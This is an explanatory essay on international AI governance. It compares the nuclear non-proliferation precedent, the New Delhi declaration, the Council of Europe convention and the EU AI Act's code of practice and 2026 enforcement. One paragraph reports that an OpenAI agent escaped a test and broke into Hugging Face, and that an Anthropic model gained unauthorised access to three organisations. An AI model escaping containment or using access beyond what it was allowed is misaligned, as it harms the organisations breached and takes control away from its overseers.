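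The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on France or China joining. Most members were more worried about a neighbouring country getting the bomb than about French or Chinese exports, and the treaty gave them inspections of that neighbour's nuclear sites. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the Soviet Union made its own allies comply. By 1990 the treaty had about 140 members, and none had withdrawn, even after India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

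France announced in June 1991 that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China followed in August. The Cold War was ending, and inspectors were uncovering a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member state. Members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, and outsiders would have no vote. China wanted to repair its reputation after killing protesters in Beijing in 1989. After France's announcement, China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that had neither joined nor said it would.

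Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have to offer France and China new terms, whereas China and India joined the ozone treaty only after its members promised money. Under the nuclear treaty, any country that had tested a bomb before 1967 already counted as a nuclear power, so France and China could keep their weapons. The fixed date also meant that other states could not get better terms by building a bomb first. An AI agreement could similarly let a late joiner keep the models it had on a past date, so that it would gain nothing by rushing to build more before it signed.

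Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not immediately change everything China did. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium. But China ended most of its nuclear cooperation with Iran in 1997, and France and China supported the treaty's permanent extension.

The non-proliferation precedent is encouraging for an AI treaty that already has one leading power. It is much weaker evidence about an AI treaty without the United States, because the United States and the Soviet Union had built the non-proliferation system and could put pressure on everyone else. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel to an AI agreement that neither leading power wants. It has more than 70 members and a procedure for nuclear powers to join and disarm, but none has used it.

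### A declaration for 86 countries and a treaty with one ratification

Both leading AI powers signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which requires almost nothing of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed it, which matches the total of 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). On safety, the declaration mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" and calls for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects". Its signatories also "took note" of a voluntary charter on wider access to AI and a voluntary platform for sharing knowledge.

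The Council of Europe's convention asks more and has less support.

| | New Delhi declaration | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 86 countries and two organisations | 20 countries and the EU have signed, and only the EU has ratified |
| United States | Endorsed | Signed, not ratified |
| China | Endorsed | Not signed |
| Main duties | None | Assess and reduce risks to human rights and democracy, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, report to other members |
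| If a state does nothing | It breaks no promise | Once the convention is in force, a member would be in breach of international law, though no court could fine it |

The gap in support is smaller than it looks from the number of signatories. The EU signed for its 27 countries, so the list in the Dutch Treaty Database covers 47 countries. Part of the remaining gap comes from the convention's European origins, since China took no part in the negotiations.

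A reluctant power also influenced the text of the convention. The United States took part as an observer and, according to press reports at the time, pressed for the duties to cover only public bodies unless a state chose otherwise. The final text leaves private companies to each party's discretion. The other states therefore accepted a weaker text and still have no American commitment, which leaves them worse off than if they had ignored the American requests.

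According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, while the United States opposes international regulation. The body could start work without American consent, but it would need permission to inspect an American laboratory.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also recommends small groups for middle powers. Each country would contribute a part of the AI supply chain that it is good at, and their dependence on one another would give the group bargaining power. One example is a chain of companies that make optical parts for AI chips. The companies are French, Israeli and Swedish, but one is American, so even this group would need some cooperation from the United States.

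### What companies must do to sell in Europe

Members can also regulate a reluctant power's companies without its government's agreement. The EU's AI Act, a law rather than a treaty, binds 27 countries to common rules even though neither leading AI power takes part. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the way EU rules spread to other countries through the market. Suppose a company earns a profit of 20 in Europe before paying 5 to comply with the rules there. It could spend another 8 on a separate European version, or another 6 to follow the rules for all its customers. It would follow them everywhere, and people in countries without such rules would benefit too. If following them everywhere cost another 12 instead, the company would build the separate version.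 If it earned only 10 in Europe, it would leave the European market.

AI companies have some reason to follow one standard everywhere, because training a second frontier model would be very expensive. But they can easily use different settings, release dates or licences in different places. In 2024 Meta's licence for its models that could read images excluded people and companies based in the EU, and the models stayed the same for everyone else.

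In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. All providers must obey the AI Act, but signing the code gives them a recognised way to prove that they do. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

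The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its duties are much more specific than those in any summit declaration. For example, a company must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the system works, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The company must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

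| Developer | Country | Response to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | Signed all of it |
| xAI | United States | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | United States | Refused |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | China | Not on the list of signatories |

The list comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the law (Euronews, 2025). xAI complained of "overreach", according to TechInformed, but still signed the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risks.

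Most leading American developers have therefore accepted safety duties that their own government did not ask for. Chinese companies have not, which is a serious gap. Several of them publish their models' weights, so Europeans can run those models even if the companies sell nothing in Europe. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 to protect personal data, but anyone could still download the model.

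### A year of questions

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

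On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

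Two incidents had made the EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

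By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices, but it had not announced a fine or a recall. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to go further and check companies' claims itself, because the strictest duties rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

The Commission may struggle to do so. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the OpenAI agent escaped, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the incidents. If it does not, a company could avoid European market rules by keeping its most dangerous work inside its own laboratories.

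There is little evidence that the code has changed what companies do outside Europe. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports OpenAI's account of how its safety work matches the code, but OpenAI had published a framework for dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the code existed. xAI published a risk framework within a month of signing, but it had already promised one at the Seoul AI summit the year before. Signing did not prevent the summer's incidents, since both companies involved had signed the code, though nobody can say whether there would have been more without it.

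### Delays and American objections

The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act, but not the rules for frontier models. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. These dates come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new enforcement powers.

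The United States has objected to the code from the beginning. In August 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules the same month. The rules for frontier models have survived so far, but American pressure may still affect how strictly the Commission enforces them.

According to a New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises, Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided in September 2026 whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so might make Europe less competitive if other countries did not follow.

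The EU is still trying to get the United States to agree to global AI rules. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss them with American lawmakers after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but did not expect quick results. Any American law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until then, Europe can use its access to American developers to learn which of its safety duties work, and other governments can copy those that do.
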